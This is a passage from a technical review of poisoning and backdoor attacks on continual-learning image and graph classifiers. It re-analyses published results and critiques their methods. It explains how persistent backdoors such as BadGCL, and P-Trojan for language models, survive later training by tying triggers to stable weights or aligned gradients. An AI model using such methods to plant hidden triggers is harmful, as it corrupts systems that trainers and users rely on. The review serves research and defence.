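Each combination had ten poisoned runs and ten clean ones. The paper gives a total of 4,480 runs, but the rows of its own table add up to 4,500:

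| Dataset | Attack | Combinations | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Label-Exchange | 36 | 720 |
| MNIST | Full-Tensor-Exchange | 45 | 900 |
| CIFAR-10 | All six | 144 | 2,880 |

That is 225 different comparisons, a more useful number than the total. The ten runs in each group used the same random seed and differed only because the software doesn't give exactly the same result every time, so they may vary less than runs with different seeds would.

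### What happened to the later tasks

On MNIST, Label-Exchange lowered accuracy on the victim class in all 36 combinations, by up to 62 points. The distance between the two tasks made no clear difference. Full-Tensor-Exchange lowered accuracy on the victim class by up to 60 points, and the losses were largest when the attacker poisoned the first task.

The CIFAR-10 results, measured just after training on the victim class, were more mixed:

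| Attack | DER | ER-ACE | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-Exchange | Down by up to 40 points | Strongly down, except for one class | Strongly down, except for one class |
| Full-Tensor-Exchange | Up for the first victim, otherwise about the same | Down for some classes | Down for some classes |
| Attraction-Preceding | About the same | Slightly down for five of eight classes, up by over 20 points for one | Up for five of eight, down for three |
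| Repulsion-Preceding | Down for four of eight, strongly up for one | Mostly the same, strongly up for one | Mostly the same, up for two and down for one |
| Attraction-Coincident | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| Repulsion-Coincident | Near zero, with one exception | Near zero, with one exception | Near zero, with one exception |

The largest drops, in the bottom two rows, show ordinary poisoning rather than carry-over, because the model was trained on bad images of a class and then did badly on good images of that same class. The size of the drops is still puzzling. On average the attacks changed fewer than half of the 5,000 training images in a task, so the model had more than 2,500 clean images to learn from, yet it scored near zero. By contrast, Pawlak's attacks lost most of their effect when only a fifth of the images in each corrupted class stayed clean. Kluss and Bunzel don't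 explain why so many clean images failed to help.

The preceding attacks do test carry-over, but the evidence for it is weak. They cover 48 combinations of attack, method and victim class. Going by the paper's descriptions, accuracy fell in 13, rose in ten and stayed about the same in the rest. Many of the falls were slight, and the repulsion attack lowered accuracy by at most about 10 points. Random variation could produce these results. Kluss and Bunzel list Attraction-Preceding as an attack on stability only, although they meant it to block the next task.

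These attacks did considerably affect the poisoned class itself, whose accuracy fell by up to 70 points under Repulsion-Preceding. The altered images may be hard for a person to spot, as Kluss and Bunzel say, but a trainer with clean test images of that class would notice the drop in accuracy.

### How strong is the evidence for carry-over?

Label-Exchange provides the best evidence, because the victim's own data is clean and accuracy fell for almost every class. But the attack is easy to detect, because the attacker relabels the entire earlier task. A trainer expecting 2s receives a batch in which every image is labeled "9", and could catch this by looking at a handful of images. Full-Tensor-Exchange is just as visible, and it requires the attacker to have the victim's images in advance. Kluss and Bunzel suggest testing versions that alter only a small part of a task, but they haven't tested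 any.

It isn't clear that Label-Exchange stops the network from learning, either. iCaRL assigns an image to the class whose stored examples have average features closest to the image's. Suppose the features form a line with 2s at 0, 4s at 8 and 9s at 10. If half of the stored examples labeled "9" are really 2s, the average for "9" moves from 10 to 5. A real 9 is then 5 away from its own class's average and only 2 away from the average for "4", so iCaRL classifies it as a 4. The features still separate 4s from 9s as well as they did before, and deleting the mislabeled examples would fix the problem.

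This can't be the whole explanation, because DER also lost up to 40 points. The attack puts one class in two different tasks, and some of the loss may come from software designed for each class to appear in only one. Kluss and Bunzel report that they had to work around automatic sorting and checks in their software library to run the attack.

Using one class per task makes the cause harder to find. Scoring images only among their own task's classes would always give 100%, so it can't separate poor learning from competition. The classes also came in a fixed order, so the effect of a class's position can't be separated from the effect of how hard it is to recognize. Kluss and Bunzel say they had no time to test other orders.

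Their evidence for catastrophic learning, in which both earlier and later tasks are damaged, is weaker than the name implies. Full-Tensor-Exchange increased forgetting by up to about 25 points on CIFAR-10, but they measured this on the poisoned class, whose training images the attacker had replaced, so it doesn't show that the model lost what it knew before the attack. The coincident attacks did lower accuracy on the clean class just before the poisoned one in many of the ER-ACE and iCaRL runs, but they provide no evidence about a clean later task.

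Kluss and Bunzel say that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied attacks on plasticity before. Pawlak and colleagues had made nearly the same claim 13 months earlier, in July 2025, and had reported lower accuracy on clean tasks that followed a poisoned one. Kluss and Bunzel's 2026 study does seem new in targeting a particular later class.

Kluss and Bunzel report later-task accuracy only immediately after training on the victim, whereas Pawlak and colleagues report it only at the end of the sequence. Kluss and Bunzel don't report whether the gap closes or widens as more classes arrive.

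## How regularization, stored examples and task position change the damage

The damage from a poisoned task depends on the trainer's choices as well as the attacker's. A trainer can use stronger regularization to preserve more of what the model has learned, keep some old examples, or start from a network that already recognizes images well. The position of the poisoned task also matters, but its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the amount of poison.

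### Regularization strength

A model that changes less during training should also learn less from poisoned data, so raising the regularization strength $\lambda$ looks like a natural defense. Pawlak and colleagues tried it with LwF on CIFAR-100, using BAIT, the attack that blurs half of the classes in a task. These are the losses in final accuracy, in points:

| $\lambda$ | Earlier tasks | Later tasks | Average over the five clean tasks |
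|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 12.6 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is the average over three earlier tasks and two later ones. The stronger penalty moved much of the damage from the later tasks to the earlier ones, but the average hardly changed.

Pawlak and colleagues attribute the smaller loss on later tasks to the model's lower plasticity. In the extreme case, a model with frozen weights can't learn anything from poison. But such a model wouldn't lose anything on earlier tasks either, so lower plasticity doesn't explain why the loss there more than doubled. If $\lambda$ kept rising, that loss would eventually have to shrink again.

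One likely reason for the increase is that a weakly regularized model has less old knowledge to lose. With $\lambda=10$, the clean model ended at 30.6% on the earlier tasks, so a 7.1-point loss was 23% of its score. With $\lambda=1$, the 3.1-point loss would be the same share if the clean model ended at about 13%.

Comparing methods by percentage points of accuracy lost can be misleading. In the main CIFAR-10 results, BAIT lowered EWC's accuracy on earlier tasks by fewer points than LwF's, but EWC lost 68% of its clean accuracy on those tasks and LwF only 30%.

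LwF's penalty could also add to the damage, because a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on rehearsal with partly blurred data. Yet the damage to later tasks was smaller with a larger $\lambda$, even though a larger $\lambda$ should pass on more of the blur shortcut if LwF passes it on through its saved copy. This may be because the stronger penalty also kept the model from learning much of the shortcut.

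A one-weight example from Hu and Duan shows how these two effects compete. Every task provides a noisy measurement $y_t$ of the same correct value, and the penalty makes the new weight a compromise between the old weight and the new data:

$$w_t=c\,w_{t-1}+(1-c)(y_t+\eta_t),\qquad c=\frac{H}{1+H}$$

Here $H$ is the strength of the penalty and $\eta_t$ is the attacker's change to the data. If the attacker shifts one task by 1, the weight is off by $1-c$ immediately afterward and by $(1-c)c^k$ after $k$ clean tasks:

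| $H$ | Error just after the poisoned task | Error after two clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

A stronger penalty reduces the error a poisoned task introduces but makes that error last longer. In the example, the strongest penalty gives the smallest error just after the poisoned task, but two clean tasks later the weakest penalty gives the smallest error and intermediate values give the largest. All the tasks in the example have the same answer, which leaves out forgetting, so the result doesn't show that weak penalties are better in general.

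No penalty works either if the attacker shifts every task by the same amount. The weight either keeps some of its starting error forever or settles on the shifted value. Hu and Duan use this case to prove that regularization alone can't guarantee recovery from frequent attacks of this kind.

### Does a high penalty protect against BrainWash?

Abbasi and colleagues varied EWC's regularization strength, $\lambda$, on ten CIFAR-100 tasks. They trained each victim with a different $\lambda$, kept it constant across tasks, and used the BrainWash attack to poison the tenth task without using that value. The attack increased forgetting at every strength, including $\lambda=500{,}000$, the best setting for the victim. Higher values weakened the attack slightly but reduced accuracy so much that Abbasi and colleagues rejected them as a defense.

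At first sight this contradicts the LwF result, in which a higher $\lambda$ increased the loss on earlier tasks. But EWC calculates its importance values before the poisoned task arrives, so its penalty pulls toward the old weights whatever the new images look like. LwF's penalty depends on the poisoned images themselves. The timing differs as well, since BrainWash's forgetting figures come from just after the poisoned task and Pawlak's come from two tasks later. The two experiments may also cover opposite sides of a peak. (The values of $\lambda$ can't settle this, because the two methods multiply it by different quantities.)

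With a very strong EWC penalty, the model never learns tasks 2 to 9 well, so it too has less to forget when the poisoned task arrives. Some of the apparent protection could therefore come from poor learning.

A better test would train one clean model up to the poisoned task, copy it, and vary $\lambda$ only while the copies train on that task. All the copies would start with the same knowledge of earlier tasks. Varying $\lambda$ only on the tasks after the poisoned one would separately measure how long the damage lasts.

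A single $\lambda$ is also a blunt tool. Hu and Duan designed a defense that sets the strength separately for each direction in which the weights can move. It assumes an attacker who adds noise that averages to zero, possibly to every task. In linear regression, the weights are most exposed in directions where the data vary little, because a small change in the labels then moves them a long way. With an EWC-like penalty, the part of the error bound due to the attack is roughly

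$$\max_j \frac{M}{T\gamma_j}$$

where $M$ is the attacker's noise budget, $T$ is the number of tasks and $\gamma_j$ measures how much the data in one task vary in direction $j$. One direction with a small $\gamma_j$ can dominate the bound. The defense adjusts the penalty to spread the exposure over several directions. On CIFAR-100 it learned faster under attack than EWC, but the proof of its advantage covers only a special case in which every task has the same correct answer and the attacker changes only the labels.

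### What stored examples protect

Pawlak and colleagues also repeated their attacks on a network that kept 2,000 old examples and mixed them into each new task's data. It used no other protection against forgetting. The clean rows give final accuracy in percent, and the other rows give the change in points. (The poisoned-task figure for BAIT on CIFAR-10 and the earlier-task changes on CIFAR-100 are worked out from the other columns and could be off by a few tenths.)

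| Dataset | Attack | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 73.9 | 74.8 | 86.4 | 79.1 |
| | BASE | +0.8 | −74.8 | +0.5 | −14.5 |
| | BAIT | −0.1 | −39.7 | +0.5 | −7.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean | 37.5 | 42.9 | 64.3 | 47.4 |
| | BASE | +0.5 | −42.9 | +0.4 | −6.8 |
| | BAIT | +0.2 | −22.4 | −0.1 | −3.7 |

The damage stayed almost entirely within the poisoned task, as it did in joint training, probably because in both cases the network kept training on sharp photographs of the old classes.

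Accuracy on the poisoned task was lower with stored examples than without them. After BASE on CIFAR-10, it was 0.0% with replay and 39.9% with LwF. With replay, as in joint training, the network could recognize the new classes by their blur alone. Overall accuracy also fell further with replay, by 14.5 points compared with 2.7 for LwF. But the replay model started far enough ahead that it still finished higher, at 64.6% compared with 57.8%.

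GDumb, the second method in this test, gives much weaker evidence that replay helps than the network that kept its weights from task to task. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania introduced GDumb in 2020. It fills a memory with a balanced sample of all the classes seen so far and, whenever it needs a classifier, trains a new network from scratch on that memory alone. This is joint training on a small dataset. No weights carry over from the poisoned task, so the design almost guarantees that the damage is contained. Accuracy on later tasks rose slightly in all four GDumb runs.

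A trainer might need fewer than 2,000 stored examples. *Neural Succession* (2026) retrained networks on 20 transitions between tasks, without an attacker, using up to 1,000 stored examples. Forgetting fell in every case as the store grew, and all 20 networks needed at most 325 examples to meet the study's 10% criterion for forgetting (the median was 100). The first 25 examples helped most where forgetting without replay was worst. If that also holds for forgetting caused by poison, even a very small store could be valuable.

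### When the store isn't clean

In Pawlak's test, the examples stored before the attack were guaranteed to be clean because the attacker could poison only one task. Pawlak and colleagues call this guarantee unrealistic. If an attacker can tamper with the stored examples or poison several tasks, replay may train the model on poisoned data again.

Ariffin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach with Adversarial Investigation*, trained a network to classify records of internet traffic as harmless or as one of seven kinds of attack, two classes at a time. After each task, an attacker gave every stored record a wrong label. Final accuracy fell from 99.95% to about 0.5%, the same as with no replay, whether the store held 1% or 10% of each class.

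The poisoned network probably learned the last task well and learned the false labels for everything else, although Ariffin and colleagues conclude that it couldn't learn even the current task. That is a severe loss of stability, with little sign of a loss of plasticity. The last task supplied 1,181 of the 227,723 test records, or 0.52%, so a network that got only that task right would have exactly the accuracy the poisoned network had. Its F1 score, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms, averaged about 0.21 over the eight classes, close to the 0.25 that would result from perfect scores on the two newest classes and zeros on the other six.

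Poisoned examples from a single task can also enter the store and harm later tasks. The learning blockers of Kluss and Bunzel lowered accuracy on later classes in both iCaRL and ER-ACE, which replay stored examples. The labels may explain the difference from Pawlak's result. A blurred cat labeled "cat" doesn't contradict anything in a later task, but a stored 2 labeled "9" does once the real 9s arrive. So a clean store can protect earlier tasks from a poisoned one, but the poisoned examples it then takes in can still damage later tasks.

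Hu and Duan compared EWC with an iCaRL-style replay method that stored five examples per class on CIFAR-100 and ten on CIFAR-10. When the attacker poisoned ten of 100 tasks, replay did better than EWC on both datasets. In a test run only on CIFAR-100, the attacker could poison every task, and replay did much worse. They attribute this to replay's lack of a penalty on weight changes, which leaves the weights freer to follow the attacker's noise. The store would also have filled up with poisoned examples.

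But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency, because the rare attack shifted all of a poisoned task's data in the same direction, while the frequent one added noise that averaged to zero. Replay may well still suit rare attacks better than frequent ones. The tasks were also random slices of one dataset rather than sets of new classes, so forgetting was less of a problem than in the class-incremental tests.

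### Poisoning a generative model

Generative replay stores no examples for an attacker to tamper with, but its generative model still learns from each task's data, including any poisoned examples. The attack by Kang and colleagues relies on that model reproducing the false labels without their triggers, which vary from image to image. While the classifier trains on the current task, it can associate the false labels with the triggers, so its accuracy on clean images stays high. The harm appears only when the next task begins and the classifier trains on generated examples of the old one.

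To check that the triggers disappear, Kang's team trained a detector to recognize them. When 90% of the training images had triggers, only about 40% of the generated images did. A fixed white square in the corner survived almost every time, so an ordinary backdoor would not have worked. Giving 25% of the images false labels, without triggers, wasn't stealthy because it pushed accuracy on the current task below 20% from the second task onward.

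In the main tests, 25% of each task's images had both a trigger and a false label. Another 15% had a trigger made for a different image and kept their correct label, which taught the classifier to respond only to matching triggers. On MNIST digits learned in pairs, accuracy on each pair was near 100% while the classifier was training on it, then fell to around 25% once training moved on. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on past tasks fell to 0%, as if there had been no replay.

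Accuracy on past tasks depended heavily on the amount of poison. It fell to about 30% when 15% of the digits had false labels, but stayed above 70% when 5% did. In another test at the 5% rate, the attacker prepared the poison on a network with a different architecture from the victim's, and accuracy on past tasks fell from 90% to 35%. Oddly, the poison did more harm despite the worse match, perhaps because the victim in that test was easier to disrupt.

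Kang's team also tried removing the most unusual 15%, 25% or 35% of replayed images before training. This helped a little, but accuracy on past digits still fell below 50%. The poisoned generator often drew one digit under another's label and turned the triggers into vague noise, so the bad images didn't stand out clearly.

These attacks poisoned every task in turn, and the trainer kept a separate generative model for each task. If only one task were poisoned, only that task's generator would learn from bad data, so the damage to other tasks would probably be smaller. Kang and colleagues point out that a trainer who keeps updating one shared generator would be more exposed, because the attacker could poison it repeatedly.

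Researchers still use generative replay. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), language models rehearse on text they generate themselves instead of stored examples, and this eliminated forgetting in a small experiment. It is unclear whether Kang's attack would work there, because the attack depends on the generator failing to reproduce the triggers, and a language model may accurately reproduce a trigger made of words.

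### Early and late poisoning

Pawlak and colleagues ran BAIT on each of the five CIFAR-10 tasks in turn, using LwF. Poisoning the first task did by far the most harm to later training. Because all five tasks are the same size, the attacker corrupted 10% of the full training set each time, so the amount of poison can't explain the result.

The first task, however, can harm four later tasks, and it trains a network that has not yet learned any features. LwF has no saved copy of the network to match at that point, so it cannot keep the network from building its first features around the difference between blurred and sharp images. Pawlak's team considers poisoning of the first task less worrying in practice, because trainers usually have more control over the first task or the starting weights than over the data for later tasks.

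Kluss and Bunzel also found early poisoning most effective when they replaced all of a task's images with images of a later MNIST digit. The loss was largest when they replaced the 0s with 9s, and it shrank as the distance between the poisoned task and its victim decreased. But the digits were in a fixed order, so only the first task could be nine steps from its victim, and that pair was always 0 and 9.

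The results at short distances are more puzzling. If two classes contain the same kind of images, the average features that iCaRL compares should be nearly identical, so it should assign about half of the victim's images to the wrong class at any distance.

BrainWash also did more damage per task when it came earlier. Abbasi and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes and measured forgetting just after poisoning the tenth, fifteenth or twentieth:

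| Poisoned task | Share of data so far | Forgetting, clean | Forgetting, poisoned | Extra forgetting per earlier task | Extra forgetting, all earlier tasks added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 10% | 1.4 | 17.5 | 16.1 | 145 |
| 15th | 6.7% | 2.2 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 174 |
| 20th | 5% | 2.2 | 14.0 | 11.9 | 226 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. When the poisoned task came later, each earlier task lost less on average, but there were more earlier tasks, so the total loss grew.

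Abbasi's team attributes the falling average to the poisoned task's shrinking share of the data. This isn't obvious, because EWC trains on one task at a time, so in all three cases the model saw only poisoned data while learning the poisoned task. The share could still matter indirectly, through a penalty that builds up as the model learns more tasks. Position and share changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Extra forgetting fell by only about a quarter while the share halved, so the two aren't proportional.

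Abbasi and colleagues kept the position fixed, splitting CIFAR-100 into five tasks and varying how much of the last one they poisoned. Forgetting increased with the amount of poison, but the attack still worked at low rates, whereas Pawlak's blur needed nearly every image in the affected classes. The missing experiment would test position alone by moving the poisoned task while keeping the poisoned share of the data so far constant, for example by making later poisoned tasks larger.

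Hu and Duan's one-weight example suggests how position alone changes the damage. If the penalty stays constant, early poison fades most by the end, because more clean tasks follow it. If the penalty grows in proportion to the amount of data already learned, the weight becomes a running average of everything seen. Poison in task $p$ then shifts the weight by $1/p$ of the attacker's change right after that task, and by $1/T$ after $T$ tasks, whatever $p$ is. The constant-penalty result agrees with the direction of BrainWash's decline. But neither penalty makes poison in the first task especially harmful in the long run, as it was in Pawlak's runs, probably because a real network's first task also shapes the features it uses for all later tasks.

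### Starting from a pretrained network

If early feature learning is the weak point, a network that already has good features should be harder to damage. Hu and Duan's results seem to support this. They froze a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection, used it to extract features from CIFAR-100 images, and trained only a final linear layer. This model's accuracy stayed steadier under rare attacks than that of a small convolutional network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to the features the frozen network already had.

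The explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes the dataset and the architecture as well as the pretraining. The attacker also added 10 to each of the 768 numbers that the frozen transformer produced for an image, rather than altering the image itself, so the experiment doesn't test how well the transformer handles blurred or specially altered photographs. In a linear layer, this addition changes a given class's score by the same amount for every image.

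Freezing does rule out some kinds of damage. Training can't change the shared features, so an attack like BrainWash can't make them unsuitable for old tasks, and a poisoned first task can't distort them. Poison can still affect the final layer, which could learn to label too many images as one new class. Freezing also reduces plasticity, because the network can't develop new features when a later task needs them.

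An experimenter could isolate the benefit of pretraining by applying the same image corruptions to three versions of one architecture: pretrained and frozen, pretrained and still learning, and trained from scratch. The second matters most for trainers who download a model and keep updating all its weights. It starts with good features, but a poisoned task can still change them.

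## Accuracy at poisoning time and at the end of the sequence

The measured damage also depends on whether the experimenter tests the model at poisoning time (just after it trains on the poisoned task) or at the end of the sequence. Training on the clean tasks in between may repair the damage, leave it unchanged, or bring out damage that no earlier test could have shown. One attack can even do more damage than another at poisoning time but less at the end of the sequence.

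### How a single poison fades

The one-weight model of Hu and Duan, in which a share $c$ of the old error survives each task, shows how much the timing of a test can matter. Suppose a clean run and a poisoned run have the same noise, and the attacker changes only task $p$, by an amount $\eta$. Subtracting one run from the other cancels the noise. The gap between them starts at $(1-c)\eta$, and every clean task multiplies it by $c$, so after $k$ clean tasks it is $(1-c)\,c^k\,\eta$. For a poison of size 1, two learners compare as follows:

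| Clean tasks since the poison | Gap with $c=0.9$ | Gap with $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.0005 |

At poisoning time the first learner looks five times as robust as the second. After three more clean tasks the second has a slightly smaller remaining gap, and after ten the first learner's gap is about 70 times as large as the second's. For a given number of clean tasks $k$, the remaining gap is largest at $c=k/(k+1)$. This is about 0.91 for ten clean tasks, so a learner with $c=0.9$ has nearly the largest possible gap when tested then, even though it did well at poisoning time.

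If the weight is a running average of all the data so far, $c$ grows from task to task and equals $(t-1)/t$ at task $t$. The gap at poisoning time is then $1/p$ of the attacker's change, and the later factors cancel in a chain:

$$\frac{1}{p}\cdot\frac{p}{p+1}\cdot\frac{p+1}{p+2}\cdots\frac{T-1}{T}=\frac{1}{T}$$

In a sequence of six tasks, poison in the first task has its full effect at poisoning time and poison in the fourth has a quarter of its full effect, but by the end of the sequence both have a sixth. Early poison therefore looks much worse if this learner is tested only at poisoning time, and position seems to make no difference if it is tested only at the end. Abbasi and colleagues measured the extra damage from earlier BrainWash attacks immediately after each attack, so that extra damage may not have lasted.

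The model's serious limitation is that all its tasks share one correct answer. Every clean task measures exactly what the attacker corrupted, so clean training always repairs the damage.

In class-incremental learning, later tasks contain no images of the old classes, and a model trained on clean data also forgets those classes. The accuracy gap between the clean and poisoned models can therefore shrink even if the poisoned model recovers no accuracy.

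### Tiny ImageNet

Pawlak and colleagues tested their four attacks on Tiny ImageNet, using LwF and a ResNet-18 network. The first task had 100 classes and the other five had 20 each. The attacker poisoned the fourth task, corrupting all of its classes in BASE and MULTIBASE and half of them in BAIT and MULTIBAIT. The first row gives the clean run's accuracy in percent, and the others give the change in points:

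| Run | Earlier tasks, poisoning time | Earlier tasks, end | Poisoned task, poisoning time | Poisoned task, end | Later tasks, end | All tasks, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 39.8 | 23.0 | 75.8 | 47.3 | 65.9 | 41.3 |
| BASE | −18.6 | −10.5 | −32.3 | −24.0 | −7.3 | −11.6 |
| BAIT | −7.3 | −5.5 | −30.6 | −13.4 | −3.9 | −6.2 |
| MULTIBASE | −0.7 | −1.1 | −11.6 | −6.0 | −1.3 | −1.9 |
| MULTIBAIT | 0.0 | −1.4 | −10.0 | −8.9 | −6.7 | −4.4 |

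At poisoning time, accuracy on the earlier tasks was 39.8% for the clean model and 21.2% for the model poisoned with BASE. At the end of the sequence, after two more clean tasks, it was 23.0% and 12.5%. The gap shrank from 18.6 points to 10.5 because the clean model lost 16.8 points during those two tasks. The poisoned model lost another 8.7 points, so the smaller gap does not reflect a recovery.

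As a share of the clean model's accuracy, the loss hardly moved, from 47% to 46%. Both models kept a little under 60% of what they had at poisoning time. When two runs keep the same fraction of their accuracy, the gap in points shrinks by that fraction and the relative gap stays where it was. (Some of the decline in both runs comes from the test getting harder. The model had 160 classes to choose from after the fourth task and 200 at the end.)

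With BAIT, the loss on earlier tasks fell from 7.3 points to 5.5, but rose from 18% to 24% as a share of clean accuracy. The paper doesn't report the spread across its runs, so a change of this size may be noise. The disagreement between the two measures is still a good reason to report both. The loss in points gives the number of extra mistakes per hundred test images, while the relative loss makes it easier to see whether the poisoned model is catching up with the clean one.

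MULTIBAIT is the clearest case for measuring accuracy at the end of the sequence. At poisoning time, the earlier tasks showed no damage, and the poisoned task had lost 10 points, the smallest loss among the four attacks. But the later tasks ended 6.7 points below the clean run, nearly as far as under BASE. An experimenter who stopped after the fourth task would have ranked MULTIBAIT as the mildest attack, or close to it.

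The cause of this delayed damage is unclear. On CIFAR-10, the network seems to have learned to give uncorrupted images the labels of the new task's clean classes. If it had done the same here, accuracy on the earlier tasks should have dropped immediately, because their test images are uncorrupted too. The network may instead have learned features that were less useful for later tasks, or forgotten those tasks faster.

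The result is also an exception to the paper's conclusion that mixing corruptions weakens an attack. MULTIBAIT did less damage than BAIT overall, but more to the later tasks.

### Where the total loss comes from

The overall figure in the last column is the plain average of the six tasks, so the earlier tasks contribute three sixths of it, the poisoned task one sixth and the later tasks two sixths. That makes it possible to split each drop. These are contributions in points, with their shares in brackets:

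| Attack | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | Sum | Average loss without the poisoned task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASE | 5.3 (45%) | 4.0 (34%) | 2.4 (21%) | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| BAIT | 2.8 (44%) | 2.2 (36%) | 1.3 (21%) | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| MULTIBASE | 0.6 (28%) | 1.0 (50%) | 0.4 (22%) | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| MULTIBAIT | 0.7 (16%) | 1.5 (34%) | 2.2 (51%) | 4.4 | 3.5 |

The sums differ from the published totals by up to 0.1 because of rounding. The damage from BASE and BAIT was spread across the tasks in almost the same proportions, though BASE did nearly twice as much. Half of MULTIBASE's small effect was on the poisoned task itself, and half of MULTIBAIT's was on later tasks.

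A plain average over tasks gives the first task only a sixth of the weight, though it had half of the 200 classes, so it is not the accuracy on all the test images. If the three earlier tasks each lost the same number of points under BASE, weighting by class would raise their share of the damage from 45% to 66%. This is only an illustration, because the paper doesn't give their losses separately.

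Pawlak and colleagues also compare BASE's total damage under LwF across datasets. The damage was 2.7 points on CIFAR-10, 9.7 on CIFAR-100 and 11.6 on Tiny ImageNet, or 4%, 20% and 28% of clean accuracy. They attribute the increase to the larger number of classes, both in the poisoned task and in total. This is plausible, but the images also differed between datasets, and the Tiny ImageNet runs used a different network.

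### Damage that fades, and gains that fade too

Accuracy on earlier tasks recovered in some of the CIFAR-100 runs with EWC. Right after the fourth task, the clean model scored 27.8% on the earlier tasks, while two of the four attacks had lowered this to 15.2% and 20.1%. By the end of the sequence, the clean model had fallen to 17.8%, and all four poisoned models scored between 17.5% and 19.0%. The model that had scored 15.2% must have gained at least 2.3 points during two clean tasks that contained none of the old classes.

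Task-recency bias may explain this recovery. The poison may have made the network even more likely to give old images the newest labels. Training on the next task makes the network less likely to predict those labels, so it can then classify some old images correctly again. If so, the attack temporarily hid the old knowledge without destroying it. Scoring each image only among its own task's classes, both at poisoning time and at the end of the sequence, would test this.

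EWC didn't recover in the same way on CIFAR-10. Under BAIT, the earlier tasks had lost 72% of their clean accuracy at poisoning time and 68% at the end of the sequence.

With LwF on CIFAR-10, BAIT reduced accuracy on the poisoned task more than BASE did at poisoning time, but less by the end of the sequence. BAIT lowered accuracy on the task's two classes by 21.4 points at first, and BASE lowered it by 10.9. At the end, the reductions were 8.3 points for BAIT and 10.3 for BASE. The model poisoned with BAIT had little left to forget. Its accuracy on the pair was 45.8% at first and 41.9% at the end, roughly what a network would get by recognizing one class and almost never predicting the other.

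Some apparent benefits also fade. In the test with 2,000 stored examples, BASE left the network at 0.1% on the poisoned CIFAR-10 pair, but accuracy on the earlier pairs rose from 84.5% to 93.0%. The network had stopped giving the two new labels to clean images, so it no longer mistook images from the four old classes for new ones. By the end, when there were ten classes, the advantage had shrunk to 0.8 points. Measuring only the earlier tasks at poisoning time could therefore give the false impression that the poison improved the network's memory.

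### Backdoors that survive later training

Clean accuracy is a poor indicator of a backdoor at either time. Researchers instead measure the attack success rate, the share of test inputs containing the trigger that the model gives the attacker's chosen label. This rate can also change greatly between poisoning time and the end of the sequence.

Ordinary backdoors often weaken as the network learns later tasks. Guo and colleagues planted three well-known kinds in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks, in a network trained with LwF. The network at first focused on the trigger, but after two or three more tasks it focused on features such as a dog's face, and all three attacks failed.

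They then looked for parts of a network that later training changes little. They trained a network on the first task with a replay method and selected 200 neurons important to that task, using the same kind of importance estimate as EWC. Four tasks later, the weights of these neurons had changed by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.36 for 200 neurons chosen at random. Their persistent backdoors tie the trigger to such stable parts. In one version, the attacker controls the training of a single task, and in the other, the attacker tampers with the code that calculates the loss.

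The one-weight model helps explain why such a backdoor could last, because its $c$ can vary from task to task. Suppose a weight responds only to the trigger. The poisoned task moves it a long way, but later tasks never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to move it back. From then on $c$ is close to 1, and the poison hardly fades. Ordinary backdoors presumably fade because they depend on weights that later tasks also use.

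*BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. The trigger is a small cluster of extra nodes attached to the target node. The attacker acts only during the first task but controls the training as well as the data, so it has much more power than an outside supplier.

The attack is built so that the gradient from the backdoor examples resembles the gradient from the clean first task. To see why this helps, write the backdoor's loss as

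$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\Phi$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss on the first task's clean data and $\Phi$ is simply the difference. The gradient of $\Phi$ is the difference between the two gradients, so if they are nearly the same, $\Phi$ changes little as the weights move. A continual learning method tries to keep $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ low, and by doing so it keeps the backdoor's loss low as well. Li and colleagues prove a bound along these lines, but it contains several constants that depend on the network, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

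They compared BadGCL with eight older graph attacks and with two attacks that they adapted from other fields. These two were the single-task backdoor from Guo and colleagues and P-Trojan, which was designed for language models in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025). The table shows some results for a citation graph with 35 tasks of two classes each, in the class-incremental setting with a replay method. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

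| Attack on the first task | Final clean accuracy | Attack success at the end | Fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | not given | not given |
| Sub-BD, an older graph attack | 13.8 | 3.1 | 96.3 |
| Single-task backdoor | 39.3 | 3.0 | 97.0 |
| P-Trojan | 58.7 | 67.9 | 32.1 |
| BadGCL | 77.9 | 98.7 | 1.1 |

The last two columns add up to more than 99% for every attack, so a test at poisoning time would probably not have told the attacks apart. By the end of the sequence, two of the backdoors had practically vanished, while BadGCL's was almost intact. Clean accuracy did not reveal BadGCL's backdoor, because it was only 0.2 points lower than in the clean run. Across the twelve combinations of dataset, method and setting in the paper's main tables, BadGCL lowered final clean accuracy by at most 2.4 points and typically by about 0.2, and its final attack success was between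 95.5% and 99.9%.

The clean accuracies of the other attacks are strange. The older attack cut average accuracy over all 35 tasks from 78% to 14%, even though each attacker could poison only a small part of the first task. Li and colleagues adapted the other attacks themselves, and a poor adaptation could have made those attacks look worse than they are. The comparison between BadGCL and the clean run doesn't depend on these adaptations.

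The single-task backdoor did far better in the task-incremental setting, ending with 83.2% attack success on the same graph with the same replay method. A backdoor that persists in one setting may therefore not persist in another.

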